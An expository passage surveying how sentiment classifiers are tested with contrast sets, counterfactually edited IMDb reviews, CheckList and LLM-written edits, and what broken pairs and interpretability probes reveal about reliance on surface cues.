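A contrast set can contain several edits of one item, whereas a minimal pair has only one. For a test of yes-or-no questions, Gardner and colleagues wrote 339 edits of 70 originals. They also scored systems by consistency rather than by breaks. Consistency is the share of contrast sets in which a system labels every item correctly, so getting both sentences in a pair wrong counts as a failure, which it did not in the contest.

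Unlike the contest's breakers, the experts were supposed to write their edits without consulting a model, except on a handful of early attempts.

Gardner and colleagues recommended listing the relevant linguistic phenomena first and recording which one each edit targets. They did this for a test about the order of events in news stories. The model they tested got 66.5% right when an edit changed the order in which the text mentioned the events, and 60.0% when it changed a conjunction such as "before". But they didn't label the film-review edits this way, so someone has to reread the review to tell whether a failure came from negation, implied criticism or missing knowledge. The Ohio State team had sorted its pairs by these differences.

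### The film-review experiment

The film reviews, originally from the website IMDb, came from *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, 2019), for which paid crowd workers had already edited them. Gardner and colleagues wrote new edits of 488 test reviews and another 100 for development. Three people spent about 70 hours writing and checking the edits, or about seven minutes per review. Each review got one edited version, so these contrast sets are pairs.

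One edit turns a reviewer who was "extremely tolerant" and "felt quite sick by the end" into one who was "extremely amused" and "felt quite happy". Another changes a "promising" premise to a "perfect" one and "copious" gags to "hilarious" ones, and reverses the verdict at the end.

| | Original reviews | Edited reviews | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 93.8% | 84.2% | 77.8% |
| People | 94.3% | 93.9% | not reported |

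The human scores come from members of the research team who hadn't written the edits, and are based on a sample of at least 100 reviews and their edited versions. These scores suggest that BERT's lower score on the edits wasn't due to garbled text or wrong labels. The 2017 pairs never had this kind of check.

BERT made at least one error on 22.2% of the pairs. A break requires exactly one error, so at most that share of pairs broke BERT, and the true figure is probably close. BERT mislabelled 6.2% of the originals and 15.8% of the edits, which add up to 22.0%, so its errors almost never fell on the same pair. This is unsurprising, because a classifier with two labels gets both versions of a label-changing pair wrong only if it swaps their labels.

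*Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation* (Bhattacharjee, Moraffah and colleagues, 2024) later tested DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on the same 488 pairs. DistilBERT labelled 96.31% of the originals and 84.84% of the edits correctly, and got both right in 81.56% of pairs. Those percentages correspond to 470 originals, 414 edits and 398 pairs, so it got exactly one version right in 88 pairs (18.0%) and neither in two.

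The high score on the originals may be misleading. Kaushik and colleagues drew their reviews from the half of the IMDb collection intended for training, and DistilBERT had been trained on IMDb. DistilBERT's training data may therefore have included the originals, but not the edits. The model scored 93.35% on ordinary IMDb test reviews.

These rates are far below the 51% average in the 2017 contest, but the difference does not measure progress, because the same classifier could easily have a much lower break rate on the IMDb pairs than on the contest's. IMDb reviews are much longer than the contest's sentences. *CORE* (2022) gives their average length as 233 words, although Kaushik and colleagues left out the longest fifth. Editors usually changed several passages in each review, so a classifier could miss one change and still respond to another. In the contest, a single "enough" or "avoided"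 might be the only clue. The contest's breakers also chose edits they expected to cause errors.

### Reading consistency against accuracy

A classifier that makes few errors can't be very inconsistent, so part of any consistency score just reflects accuracy. Johnson and Marasović (2023), in *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?*, worked out the possible range. If a classifier gives *a* correct answers on *n* pairs, the number of pairs *c* that it gets entirely right must satisfy

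$$\max(0,\,a-n)\;\le\; c\;\le\;\lfloor a/2\rfloor$$

For example, a system that gives 150 correct answers on 100 pairs makes 50 errors. It gets both answers right on 50 pairs if each error falls on a different pair, but on 75 pairs if the errors fall two to a pair.

To show where a result lies in this range, they proposed relative consistency. Suppose that the same number of correct answers were scattered at random among the sentences. The probability of getting exactly *c* pairs entirely right would be

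$$P(c\mid a)=\frac{\binom{n}{c}\binom{n-c}{a-2c}\,2^{\,a-2c}}{\binom{2n}{a}}$$

The numerator counts the ways to choose the fully correct pairs, the half-correct pairs, and the correct sentence in each half-correct pair. The denominator counts all the ways to place the correct answers. Relative consistency is the total probability of a result no higher than the one observed.

In one of their examples, a model with 65% accuracy and 45% consistency has a relative consistency of 93.0%. A model with 75% accuracy and 55% consistency has a relative consistency of only 37.1%. The second model is more useful, but the first gets more whole pairs right than expected for its accuracy.

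The measure also distinguishes two results from Gardner and colleagues that had nearly equal consistency, 17.3% for a grammatical parser and 17.6% for a reading-comprehension model. The parser's average accuracy was higher, at 55.3% compared with 40.1%, but its relative consistency was close to zero, while the other model's was 97.8%. The parser had to choose which word a phrase such as "with great urgency" belonged to, and it almost always made the same choice regardless of the phrase's wording.

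Johnson and Marasović didn't calculate relative consistency for the film reviews. Their formula gives BERT well under 1%, because it rarely got both reviews in a pair wrong. It gives DistilBERT about 17%, although DistilBERT got both reviews wrong in only two pairs, so a few pairs can greatly change the result when a classifier is accurate. The formula also assumes that all items are equally hard, which Johnson and Marasović acknowledge is false. For label-changing film reviews, a low value mainly means that the classifier usually errs by giving both reviews in a pair the same label.

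### CheckList

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, kept the linguistic categories that the IMDb edits lack. Their method, CheckList, sorts tests by ability, such as handling negation or names, and uses three types of test adapted from software engineering:

- A minimum functionality test uses simple sentences with known labels. A template with slots for a negation, a verb and a noun can produce hundreds of these, including "I didn't love the food."
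- An invariance test makes an edit that shouldn't affect the answer, such as replacing one city with another.
- A directional expectation test makes an edit with a predictable effect. Adding "You are lame." to a tweet shouldn't make its sentiment score more positive.

In November 2019, Ribeiro and colleagues tested commercial sentiment services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon. They also tested BERT and RoBERTa after training both on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, the source of the contest's training data. The table gives failure rates on five of the functionality tests.

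| Example | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The food is not poor." | 18.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% | 13.2% | 2.6% |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 84.8% | 7.2% |
| "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great." | 98.4% | 100% | 100% | 74.0% | 30.2% |
| "Some people think you are excellent, but I think you are nasty." | 45.4% | 62.4% | 68.0% | 38.8% | 30.0% |
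| "Do I think the pilot was fantastic? No." | 96.8% | 90.8% | 81.6% | 55.4% | 54.8% |

For the first two tests, both "positive" and "neutral" counted as correct, so their labels were less open to dispute than the contest's labels for faint praise.

BERT and RoBERTa had similar accuracy on ordinary treebank sentences, 92.7% and 94.8%, but differed by almost 78 percentage points on the second test. BERT was still 91.5% accurate on the ordinary sentences that contained a negation. It evidently handled most of the negations that reviewers write, or had enough other clues, but failed when the sentiment depended on a "wasn't" at the end.

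The failure rates don't measure how often such errors occur in real use. Sentences from one template are nearly identical, so a classifier that can't handle the pattern will fail on almost all of them, and few people would write the sentence about Tuesday. The method is more useful for finding faults. In a session of about five hours, Microsoft's own team wrote about 20 tests with it and found many previously unknown bugs, even though the team already had a set of negation tests.

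### Crowd workers' edits as training data

Kaushik and colleagues wanted edited reviews mainly for training. They paid workers 65 cents per edit to reverse a review's sentiment while keeping the text coherent and making no unnecessary changes. The final collection has 2,440 reviews, each with one edited version.

Two workers edited each review, and they seldom changed the same places. Their edits overlapped by 25.5% on average, where 100% means identical locations. The overlap fell from 41.6% for the shortest reviews to 16.2% for the longest, so a long review has many possible small edits and no single minimal one.

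Several of the common edits resemble those in the contest. Workers changed "is fantastic" to "is supposed to be fantastic", put "deep" and "realistic" in scare quotes, and replaced a rating of 3 stars with 8. Kaushik and colleagues identified eight such patterns but didn't report how often each occurred or how classifiers performed on it.

They then trained classifiers with and without the edits. The table shows accuracy for BERT and for a Bi-LSTM, an older type of network that reads text in both directions.

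| Training reviews | Bi-LSTM, originals | Bi-LSTM, edits | BERT, originals | BERT, edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 originals | 79.3% | 55.7% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 3,400 originals | 80.4% | 59.6% | 90.2% | 86.1% |
| 1,700 originals and their edits | 81.5% | 92.0% | 88.5% | 95.1% |
| 19,000 originals | 86.3% | 68.0% | 93.2% | 88.3% |

Adding edited reviews to the training data raised accuracy on edited reviews much more than adding more original reviews did. In the original reviews, "horror" tended to appear in negative reviews and "romantic" in positive ones. Workers left such words unchanged when they reversed a review's sentiment, so in the combined data each word appeared equally often with both labels and no longer helped predict the label.

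Some of the improvement may come from learning the workers' editing habits. After training on both versions, the two networks scored higher on edited reviews than on the originals, which suggests that the edits contained especially clear cues. Words such as "great", "amazing" and "bad" were among the most frequent insertions. BERT could distinguish edited reviews from originals 77.3% of the time.

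Tests on other kinds of text are better evidence, because no worker had edited that text. Training on both original and edited versions, rather than on 3,400 originals, raised BERT's accuracy from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon reviews, from 79.3% to 82.9% on tweets, and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp reviews.

*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) describes a limitation of training on hand-edited pairs. A text usually has several features that genuinely express its sentiment, but an editor may change only a few, so a classifier trained on the pairs can learn to rely on those few and neglect the rest. Consistent with this, Howard, Singer and colleagues had a language model make larger and more varied changes in *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022), and found that in some settings these worked better as training data than the human edits.

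The experts' edits seem to have been harder than the crowd workers'. Gardner and colleagues used the same BERT set-up as Kaushik and colleagues, and their model scored 93.8% on the original reviews. Of Kaushik and colleagues' BERT models, the one trained on 19,000 reviews came closest to that score, with 93.2%. It scored 88.3% on the crowd workers' edits of the 488 test reviews, about four points more than Gardner and colleagues' model scored on the experts' edits of the same reviews.

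### Edits written by language models

Bhattacharjee and colleagues used language models to edit the reviews. When they prompted GPT-4o to reverse a review's sentiment with minimal changes, DistilBERT's prediction changed for 99.6% of the edited reviews. But GPT-4o rewrote much of the text. On a scale from 0 (identical texts) to 1 (completely different texts), its versions differed from the originals by 0.56 on average, compared with 0.136 for the experts' edits. When they prompted GPT-4 to first list the words responsible for the label and then change as few of them as possible, the difference was only 0.142, and DistilBERT's prediction changed for 97.2% of the edited reviews.

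The researchers also asked language models for harder versions of reviews that kept the original label, but some models made the reviews easier to classify. DistilBERT scored 93.35% on the ordinary reviews, 95.4% on GPT-4o's versions and 94.0% on GPT-4o-mini's. It scored 88.8% on GPT-3.5's versions and 84.8% on those by Llama 2 13B, a small open model. Nobody checked the labels, so those last two sets weren't necessarily better tests. A weaker model may have garbled a review or changed its sentiment by mistake.

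A more recent method has a language model revise its edit until a classifier changes its answer. Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026), in *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement*, gave the model feedback after each failed attempt, such as the classifier's confidence or the words that had influenced it most. Qwen3-32B changed BERT's answer on 68.4% of IMDb reviews with a single direct request, and on 97–100% with feedback, depending on the type of feedback.

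This flip rate is very different from a break rate because, without gold labels for the edited reviews, a changed answer could be a correct response to reversed sentiment or a sign of oversensitivity. The method also keeps revising any edit that doesn't change the classifier's answer, so it would replace the pairs that expose insensitivity.

Such edits can still be useful for training. In the same study, a classifier trained only on original reviews scored 50.1% on human-edited ones. Adding human edits to the training data raised this to 91.3%, and the best set of model-written edits raised it to 90.9%. The 50.1% baseline was unusually low, though, since BERT had scored 82.2% without edits in Kaushik and colleagues' experiments. Edits with a higher flip rate also did not always make better training data. The edits with the highest flip rate for a single type of feedback (98.4%) raised accuracy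 to only 72.0%, while the best training set had a flip rate of 96.8%.

In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) had each of ten language models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families label a text, edit it to reverse its own label, and label the result. Across film reviews and a logical-inference task, the share of edits that worked rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size. Larger models also concentrated their edits more on passages that people had marked as evidence for the label. On film reviews, models could often succeed by swapping a few sentiment words, so the results don't show whether they could write the subtler edits of the 2017 contest.

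### Newer results on hand-edited reviews

Newer classifiers now score almost as well on the crowd workers' edits as on the original reviews. In *SALAD*, Bae, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained a large version of RoBERTa on the original reviews from Kaushik and colleagues. It scored 94.1% on original test reviews and 92.3% on edited ones, so it misclassified one or both reviews in at most 13.6% of the pairs.

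Adding the human edits to the training data raised accuracy on edited reviews to 95.5% but lowered it slightly on the originals. Bae and colleagues' own method, which uses edits by GPT-4o-mini and trains the classifier to ignore less important words, reached 95.9% on the edited reviews.

Training on human edits had mixed results on other texts. On sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, it raised accuracy from 79.4% to 88.7%. But simple random changes, such as deleting words or inserting synonyms, raised it to 89.7% without reversing any labels. On Yelp reviews, the human edits reduced accuracy from 94.9% to 92.2%. The improvement on short sentences may therefore come more from variety in the training data than from reversing the sentiment.

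Language models can classify reviews without special training. Mistral Large scored 96% on ordinary IMDb reviews in *LAMP* (2025). The closest result on edited reviews comes from *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, where the DeepSeek model was highly consistent.

A search of arXiv, a repository of research papers, found no study that reran the 2017 pairs on BERT or any later language model, so it is unclear how many of them would still make a current system fail. Testing them would take little effort because there are only 287 pairs.

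## What a broken pair shows about reliance on surface cues

Li and colleagues drew a strong conclusion from the contest, that the best statistical models had "only minimal 'understanding' of natural language". Mahler and colleagues called their own results suggestive and thought their sample too limited for anything firmer. A broken pair shows only that a classifier got one sentence right and the other wrong. To conclude from this that the classifier relies on surface cues, one has to assume five things:

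1. The gold labels of both sentences are right.
2. The sentences differ only in the respect that the edit targets.
3. The classifier failed because it missed that difference.
4. It fails in the same way on enough other items.
5. Reliance on surface cues explains these failures better than anything else does.

Even if all five assumptions hold, the conclusion is only probable, because the last one compares surface cues only with other explanations people have thought of.

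### Disputed labels

The contest organisers collected labels from crowd workers so that teams could check for large disagreements, but the breakers' own labels still counted as correct. Ettinger and colleagues later reviewed the pairs and found some of the breakers' labels questionable.

If a classifier answers only "positive" or "negative", one wrong gold label reverses whether a pair counts as a break, because it changes whether the classifier is scored as right on that sentence. Ohio State's pair about "one of the worst movies of the year" broke no system when both versions were labeled negative. Someone who takes "This is not one of the worst movies of the year" as mild praise would label it positive, and the pair would then have broken every two-label classifier.

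Mislabelled sentences also tend to collect among a classifier's failures, because a right answer to one is scored as an error. Barnes, Øvrelid and Velldal (2019), in *Sentiment analysis is not solved! Assessing and probing sentiment classification*, trained four classifiers on each of six collections of sentences and picked out the 1,113 test sentences that all four got wrong. They judged the gold label clearly incorrect for 277 of these, or 25%. Those 277 make up less than 4% of the roughly 7,160 test sentences.

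If a quarter of Ohio State's pairs also had one wrong label each, and the errors were spread evenly over broken and unbroken pairs, correcting them would lower the average break rate for two-label classifiers from 72.6% to about 61%. If all the errors were in broken pairs, the rate would fall to about 48%. Faulty labels at that rate could therefore explain a sizeable part of the result, but not most of it. A wrong label matters more when a conclusion rests on a single pair.

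### Oversized edits and errors on the original sentence

Ettinger and colleagues also found that some breakers had changed their sentences significantly, in ways that may not have fitted the organisers' idea of a minimal pair. A clear example is the edit that turned a romantic comedy into a horror film and an insult into praise. The researchers recommended a concrete definition of a minimal pair for future contests and an outside review of the pairs. Even small edits can include an unplanned change. When the Ohio State team removed "not" from "he has not quite brought it off", it also removed "he".

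A breaker who has to change more than one thing can also write versions that make each change separately. The Utrecht edit of the *Oldboy* review replaced Shakespeare, Beckett and Dostoyevsky together. Replacing one author at a time would show whether any single name was enough to change a classifier's answer.

Even when the edit is small, the targeted difference may not be the cause of a failure. Ettinger and colleagues published every classifier's answers for seven pairs, which contain 25 breaks. In 17 of these, the classifier mislabelled the edited sentence. In the other eight, it mislabelled the original but got the edited sentence right. The organisers chose the seven pairs because they looked interesting, so the proportion may differ in the whole collection.

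One of Melbourne's original sentences, which includes the words "doesn't get any more meaty and muscular than this", is praise. The edited version moves "this" to the beginning and is labeled negative. Strawman, DCNN and the Melbourne network trained on whole sentences classified both versions as negative, so they got the original wrong, perhaps because of "doesn't". The network trained on phrases classified both as positive. All four results count equally as breaks, but only the phrase-trained network misclassified the breakers' edited sentence.

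Unknown words, stripped punctuation and neutral answers can also cause failures, and a classifier can detect an edit but give it too little weight. The published contest answers are labels without scores, so they don't show whether "just willing enough" moved any classifier slightly towards "positive".

Edits that make a sentence easier can help identify why a classifier fails. Suppose a classifier mislabels "could have been a gorgeous adaptation" but correctly labels "is not a gorgeous adaptation". It evidently handles the rest of the sentence, so "could have been" is the likely problem. The rules allowed such edits, but almost all of the edits by Mahler and colleagues made sentences harder.

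### Few items of each kind

A failure on one sentence could be an accident. Mahler and colleagues wrote that a test should contain enough instances of each construction to indicate a system's capabilities reliably, and theirs often didn't. They had only two pairs with scare quotes, and both broke all six classifiers. If those two were a random sample of such pairs, a classifier that breaks on as few as 22% of such pairs would still be compatible with the result at the usual 95% level. Ten breaks out of ten would raise that lower limit to 74%.

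Testing more classifiers doesn't solve this, because all of them may stumble over the same odd feature of one sentence.

### Failures on sentences nobody edited

The Ohio State team also questioned whether its examples were natural and whether they represented the hard cases in real text. The sentences collected by Barnes and colleagues are a good test of this because nobody wrote or altered them to defeat a classifier. They come from film, hotel and product reviews, news reports, tweets and other short online posts. The researchers took the sentences that all four of their classifiers got wrong and removed those with faulty labels, which left 836. The classifiers were a word-counting program, a network that reads a sentence in both directions, and two systems built on the language models ELMo and BERT.

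Barnes and colleagues annotated the failures for linguistic phenomena, several of which match the contest's edits. The counts seem to cover all 1,113 sentences, since the same list includes the 277 faulty labels.

| Phenomenon | Sentences | Example | Closest kind of contest edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 97 | "I don't think it is a particularly interesting film" | word form and structure |
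| World knowledge | 81 | "Adam Sandler is to Gary Cooper what a gnat is to a racehorse" | world knowledge |
| Comparison | 68 | "in the shadow of its two older, more accessible Qatsi siblings" | word form and structure |
| Sarcasm or irony | 58 | "If Melville is creatively a great whale, this film is canned tuna" | what the speaker implies |
| Shifters | 50 | "We miss the quirky amazement" | literal meaning |
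| Modality | 38 | "I thought it could have been more" | literal meaning |
| Morphology | 31 | "It's hyper-cliched" | word form and structure |

Some of these sentences closely resemble those from the contest. The one about Adam Sandler depends on an actor's reputation, as does the contest's comparison with a Jim Carrey comedy, and "could have been" appears in both collections. "Morphology" is a looser match, because it mostly covers playful words such as "fan-freakin-tastic" rather than negating prefixes. Reviewers do write the kinds of sentences the breakers invented, and classifiers get some of them wrong. This answers the general objection that such sentences are unnatural, but not the complaint that a particular edit, such as "has quite brought it off", sounds odd.

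The collection is less useful for judging how much these constructions matter. Because a sentence can have several annotations, the seven phenomena in the table occur in at most 423 of the 1,113 sentences (38%). After faulty labels, the most common annotations were for no sentiment (214), mixed sentiment (185) and non-standard spelling or hashtags (180). The contest had no neutral label, and its edits didn't target spelling.

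The counts also don't show which phenomena are hardest. Negation occurs in about 9% of the failures, but it wouldn't be a special difficulty if it also occurred in 9% of the sentences that classifiers got right. Some of the errors, such as calling a strongly negative sentence merely negative, would not have counted in the contest. The Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which has five possible labels, supplied 361 of the 836 sentences, and 186 of those have a "strong" label.

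### When a negation doesn't matter

For negation, Barnes and colleagues compared samples of negated sentences that the classifiers had labelled correctly and incorrectly. Neither the choice of negating word nor its distance from the relevant sentiment word made a difference. The distance averaged 2.7 words in the failures and 2.5 in the successes. Negation of a whole clause, as in "I don't think it is...", occurred in 8% of the failures and 3% of the successes.

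Barnes and colleagues found the large difference in what they called irrelevant negation, where a sentence contains a negation but expresses its sentiment outside the negation's scope. "I don't usually write reviews, but this film is superb" would be an example. Irrelevant negation made up 80% of the correctly classified sample and only 25% of the misclassified one. They concluded that classifiers learn to ignore most negations.

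A classifier that ignored every "not" would produce this pattern, and so would one that tried to interpret negation and often failed. The first would usually get the sentence about writing reviews right and "this film is not superb" wrong. The other 20% of the correct sample contained relevant negation, so the classifiers either interpreted some negations or found the right label from other words. The result is still good evidence from unedited text that accuracy on negated sentences can greatly overstate how well a classifier handles negation.

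### Whether surface cues are the best explanation

The contest's two n-gram systems, Strawman and bag-of-n-grams, use only short runs of words, so they rely on surface cues by design. A broken pair may show which cue misled them, but it adds no evidence of that general reliance. Such evidence is needed for the networks that could in principle use more of the sentence.

The clearest case is RNTN, the network that uses a grammatical tree, which broke about as often as the n-gram systems. One plausible explanation is that it also relied on surface cues, despite a design that allowed for more. But RNTN had handled simple negation much better than a word-counting classifier in its developers' own experiment, so the pairs may instead have been a poor measure of what the tree contributed. Parser errors, neutral answers and faulty labels could all have hidden an advantage. Li and colleagues said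 they couldn't explain RNTN's results without further analysis of the model.

Ettinger and colleagues found that most successful pairs broke several systems together. We would expect this if all the systems used similar cues, such as treating "bizarre" and "repulsive" as signs of a negative review. Several of the systems were trained on the treebank, so they could have learned the same cues from it. But a wrong gold label would also make all the systems appear to fail if they all interpreted the sentences correctly. Agreement among the systems therefore supports the cue explanation only for pairs whose labels are reliable.

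A lack of relevant training examples is another possible explanation. Barnes and colleagues trained BERT on 155,019 rated phrases from the treebank instead of 8,544 sentences, then tested both versions on their collection of difficult sentences. Accuracy rose from 23.9% to 38.6% on sentences with negation and from 13.9% to 31.9% on sentences with words such as "very" or "incredibly". It rose only from 11.7% to 13.3% on comparisons, and fell from 33.3% to 24.4% on sentences with shifters such as "miss". On this evidence, some failures on negation come from insufficient training, and more phrases would help less with comparisons.

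The comparison is biased towards the phrase-trained version, though. The sentence-trained BERT was one of the four classifiers used to select the collection, so it scored zero on the 361 treebank sentences by definition. Its overall accuracy was 23.0%, against 31.1% for the phrase-trained version, a difference of about 68 sentences. That whole difference could come from the phrase-trained version making different mistakes on the treebank sentences.

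Li and colleagues suspected that their sentence-trained network treated the phrase "the performance is" as positive, and that it had learned similar associations with names of people and places. Their suspicion about the phrase is the most specific evidence of a surface cue in the contest. The network could have learned the cue from its training data, but testing this would require adding or removing the phrase and checking whether the network's output changes.

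### Why a pass shows less than a failure

A single valid failure refutes the claim that a classifier always handles a construction, and repeated failures refute the claim that it usually does. Passing is weaker evidence that the classifier can handle the construction, because there are often several ways to reach the right answer.

Three Ohio State pairs broke no system and are negative in both versions. Wording such as "worst movies" remains after the edit, so a classifier that works out the whole meaning and one that only spots keywords will both answer "negative" twice.

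Leaving strong negative words in an edited sentence is a flaw when they match the correct label, because a keyword spotter can then pass. In the pair with "just willing enough", "bizarre" and "repulsive" remain, but the correct label changes to positive. A keyword spotter would fail on that edited sentence, so a pass would have been evidence that a system used more than keywords.

Bayes' rule expresses the difference. Let *A* be the hypothesis that a classifier works out the meaning of a construction, and *K* the hypothesis that it answers from surface cues of any kind:

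$$\frac{P(A\mid \text{pass})}{P(K\mid \text{pass})}=\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid A)}{P(\text{pass}\mid K)}\times\frac{P(A)}{P(K)}$$

Both kinds of classifier almost always pass the pair about a film "big on slogans", so the first fraction on the right is about 1 and a pass barely changes the odds.

Suppose that on a better pair a classifier of type *A* passes 95% of the time, while one of type *K* passes half the time because some cue happens to work. A pass then multiplies the odds in favour of *A* by only 1.9 (95/50), while a failure multiplies the odds in favour of *K* by 10 (50/5).

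Passing many varied pairs can be strong evidence that a classifier doesn't rely on surface cues, but only the cues that the test writer thought of. A classifier that reacts to "cliche" alone would misclassify "avoided every cliche". One that had learned "avoided" as a favourable word would classify it correctly, and the test would need a sentence such as "avoided every chance to be funny" to catch that.

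A failure is evidence that a classifier lacks a particular ability only if the classifier can handle everything else in the sentence. The Jim Carrey comparison, for example, does not show whether it can.

### Removing a suspected cue

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, carried out the kind of test that the suspicion about "the performance is" would need. Their method has three main steps:

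1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a small program that returns "true" or "false" for any text.
2. Statistical tests keep the patterns that go with one label in two separate parts of the data.
3. A language model rewrites texts to remove a pattern while keeping the correct label, and the researchers measure how much the classifier's probability for the associated label falls.

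They first used the method on a task where the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another. BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns they tested, and RoBERTa on six. One pattern combined "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second. The odds of the associated label were about ten times as high in the data when this pattern was present, yet neither model relied on it. A strong association in the training data therefore does not prove that a classifier uses a cue.

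For sentiment, BERT was tested on single sentences from the treebank and on full IMDb reviews. Ten patterns in each collection raised the odds of a label about fivefold on average, and 13 of the 20 occurred often enough for the rewriting test. BERT relied on none of those 13. Removing a pattern lowered the probability of the associated label by only about 0.3 percentage points on the treebank and 0.7 points on IMDb. Further training to reduce dependence on the patterns also left BERT's accuracy on IMDb almost unchanged.

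Ravuru and Srivastava had expected this. They argue that words of praise and blame correlate with sentiment labels because people use those words to express sentiment, which the task measures. By contrast, the word "never" has no necessary connection with whether one sentence contradicts another.

The result is weaker evidence against reliance on surface cues than it may appear. A rewrite has to preserve the sentiment, so an editor will probably replace "awful" with a word like "dreadful". A classifier that only counted unfavourable words would give the same answer to both versions. The test can show that BERT doesn't depend on one particular word, but it can't show that BERT takes account of how the words combine, which is the ability the contest pairs were meant to measure. The sentiment experiment also covered only one model and one training run.

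A classifier should treat the word "awful" as evidence of negative sentiment, but it makes a mistake if it also labels "I thought it would be awful, but it wasn't" as negative.

### Evidence from inside language models

Researchers can also look for sentiment in a model's internal activity. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) describes a 2017 experiment that found a single unit in a text-generating network whose activity reflected the sentiment of the text. The network wrote negative continuations when the researchers fixed the unit at zero and positive ones when they fixed it at one. This shows that the unit influenced the output, but not whether the network set it by matching words or by interpreting sentences.

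Studies from 2026 have tried to separate the two, using open models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. These models are small by current standards, so the findings may not apply to the strongest ones.

For *Whether, Not Which* (2026), Keeman wrote 96 short scenes that evoke an emotion without naming one. In a scene of grief, a table is set for two, one plate is untouched, and a photo and a small urn are across from the woman's seat. Each scene had a matching neutral scene. Keeman trained probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input, and in all six models they separated emotional from neutral scenes almost perfectly. To check that the probes weren't just detecting vivid writing, Keeman tried one on 24 detailed scenes without emotional content. The probe gave these scenes an average 4% probability of being emotional, compared with 99.9% for the emotional scenes.

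The probe was worse at identifying which of eight emotions a scene evoked when the text had no emotion words. Its score for ranking the right emotion fell by 5–7% in the smallest models and by 1–2% in the larger ones. Keeman also disabled attention in one layer at a time in an instruction-tuned model with about a billion parameters. Accuracy fell by more than 20% for only one of the 16 layers when texts had emotion words, but for 12 layers when scenes had none. The emotion words seem to have given this small model a shortcut that let it do without most of the other processing.

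A text without emotion words can still contain revealing ones, such as "urn". *AIPsy-Affect* (Keeman, 2026) expanded the collection to 192 pairs of scenes. In one pair, a father finds either that his brother has emptied his daughter's college fund or that the fund has grown by 4%. Keeman ran VADER, a program that scores text using a list of sentiment words, on the scenes, and its scores for the emotional and neutral ones differed significantly. None of the listed words it found named an emotion, but they included "death", "died" and "wrong". VADER separated the two groups much less well than the probes did, and often gave positive emotions negative scores. But the probes were trained on these scenes and VADER wasn't, so a word-counting classifier with the same training would be a fairer comparison.

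The same paper shows how much a conventional classifier can depend on emotion words. A version of RoBERTa trained to label emotions assigned the intended emotion to 82.5% of texts that contained such words, but to 5.2% of the scenes without them. It still gave the emotional scenes higher emotion scores than the neutral ones.

A model that distinguishes emotional from neutral text may not distinguish praise from criticism. *Negative Before Positive* (Venkatesh, 2026) compared good and bad news on the same topic, using prompts such as "I just got accepted into my dream PhD program today" and the same sentence with "rejected from" in place of "accepted into". A third, neutral version mentioned only an email about the programme. Venkatesh measured whether each prompt made three models more likely to begin their replies with words such as "congratulations" than with words such as "sorry" or "noted".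 Compared with the neutral version, the good and bad news shifted this likelihood in opposite directions for 69%, 80% and 85% of the prompts in the three models.

A model that reacted only to the topic would have moved in the same direction both times, so the result rules that out. It doesn't rule out word matching, because "accepted" and "rejected" are strong cues. Bad news had its largest effect in the early layers of all three models, and good news in the middle or later ones. Venkatesh suggests that words like "rejected" and "failed" may be distinctive enough for a model to detect without much context. A prompt such as "The committee rejected the complaint against me" would test this, because it uses "rejected" to report good news.

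Du, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, asked whether models represent sentiment on a single scale. They had GPT-4o describe 221 events, each with a good and a bad outcome, in four tones and for four audiences. They then recorded how the internal activity of Llama, Mistral and Gemma models differed between the two outcomes. The average difference pointed in nearly the same direction whatever the tone or audience. For an individual pair of texts, however, this shared direction accounted for only 17–30% of the squared length of the difference. Part of the rest varied systematically with tone and audience.

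The models therefore represent more than a single level of positivity. But the good and bad versions also used different words. One, for example, said that a restaurant had communicated a change "inadequately". The shared direction could still partly reflect favourable and unfavourable vocabulary.

Finding sentiment in a model's activity also doesn't show that the model uses it to choose a label. Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, tested this with two Qwen2.5 models. They identified patterns of activity for eight emotions, such as joy and anger, and trained a probe on the strength of these patterns alone. The probe labelled 88.7% of tweets correctly with the smaller model and 90.7% with the larger one. The researchers then removed the patterns while the models themselves classified the tweets. This lowered accuracy by only 2.4 and 1.1 percentage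 points more than removing random activity of about the same size.

On film-review sentences from the treebank, the extra loss was 0.7 and 0.6 points, neither statistically significant. The models may make little use of these patterns when they classify a review. Or they may store the same information elsewhere, so removing one copy would do little harm even if they normally used it.
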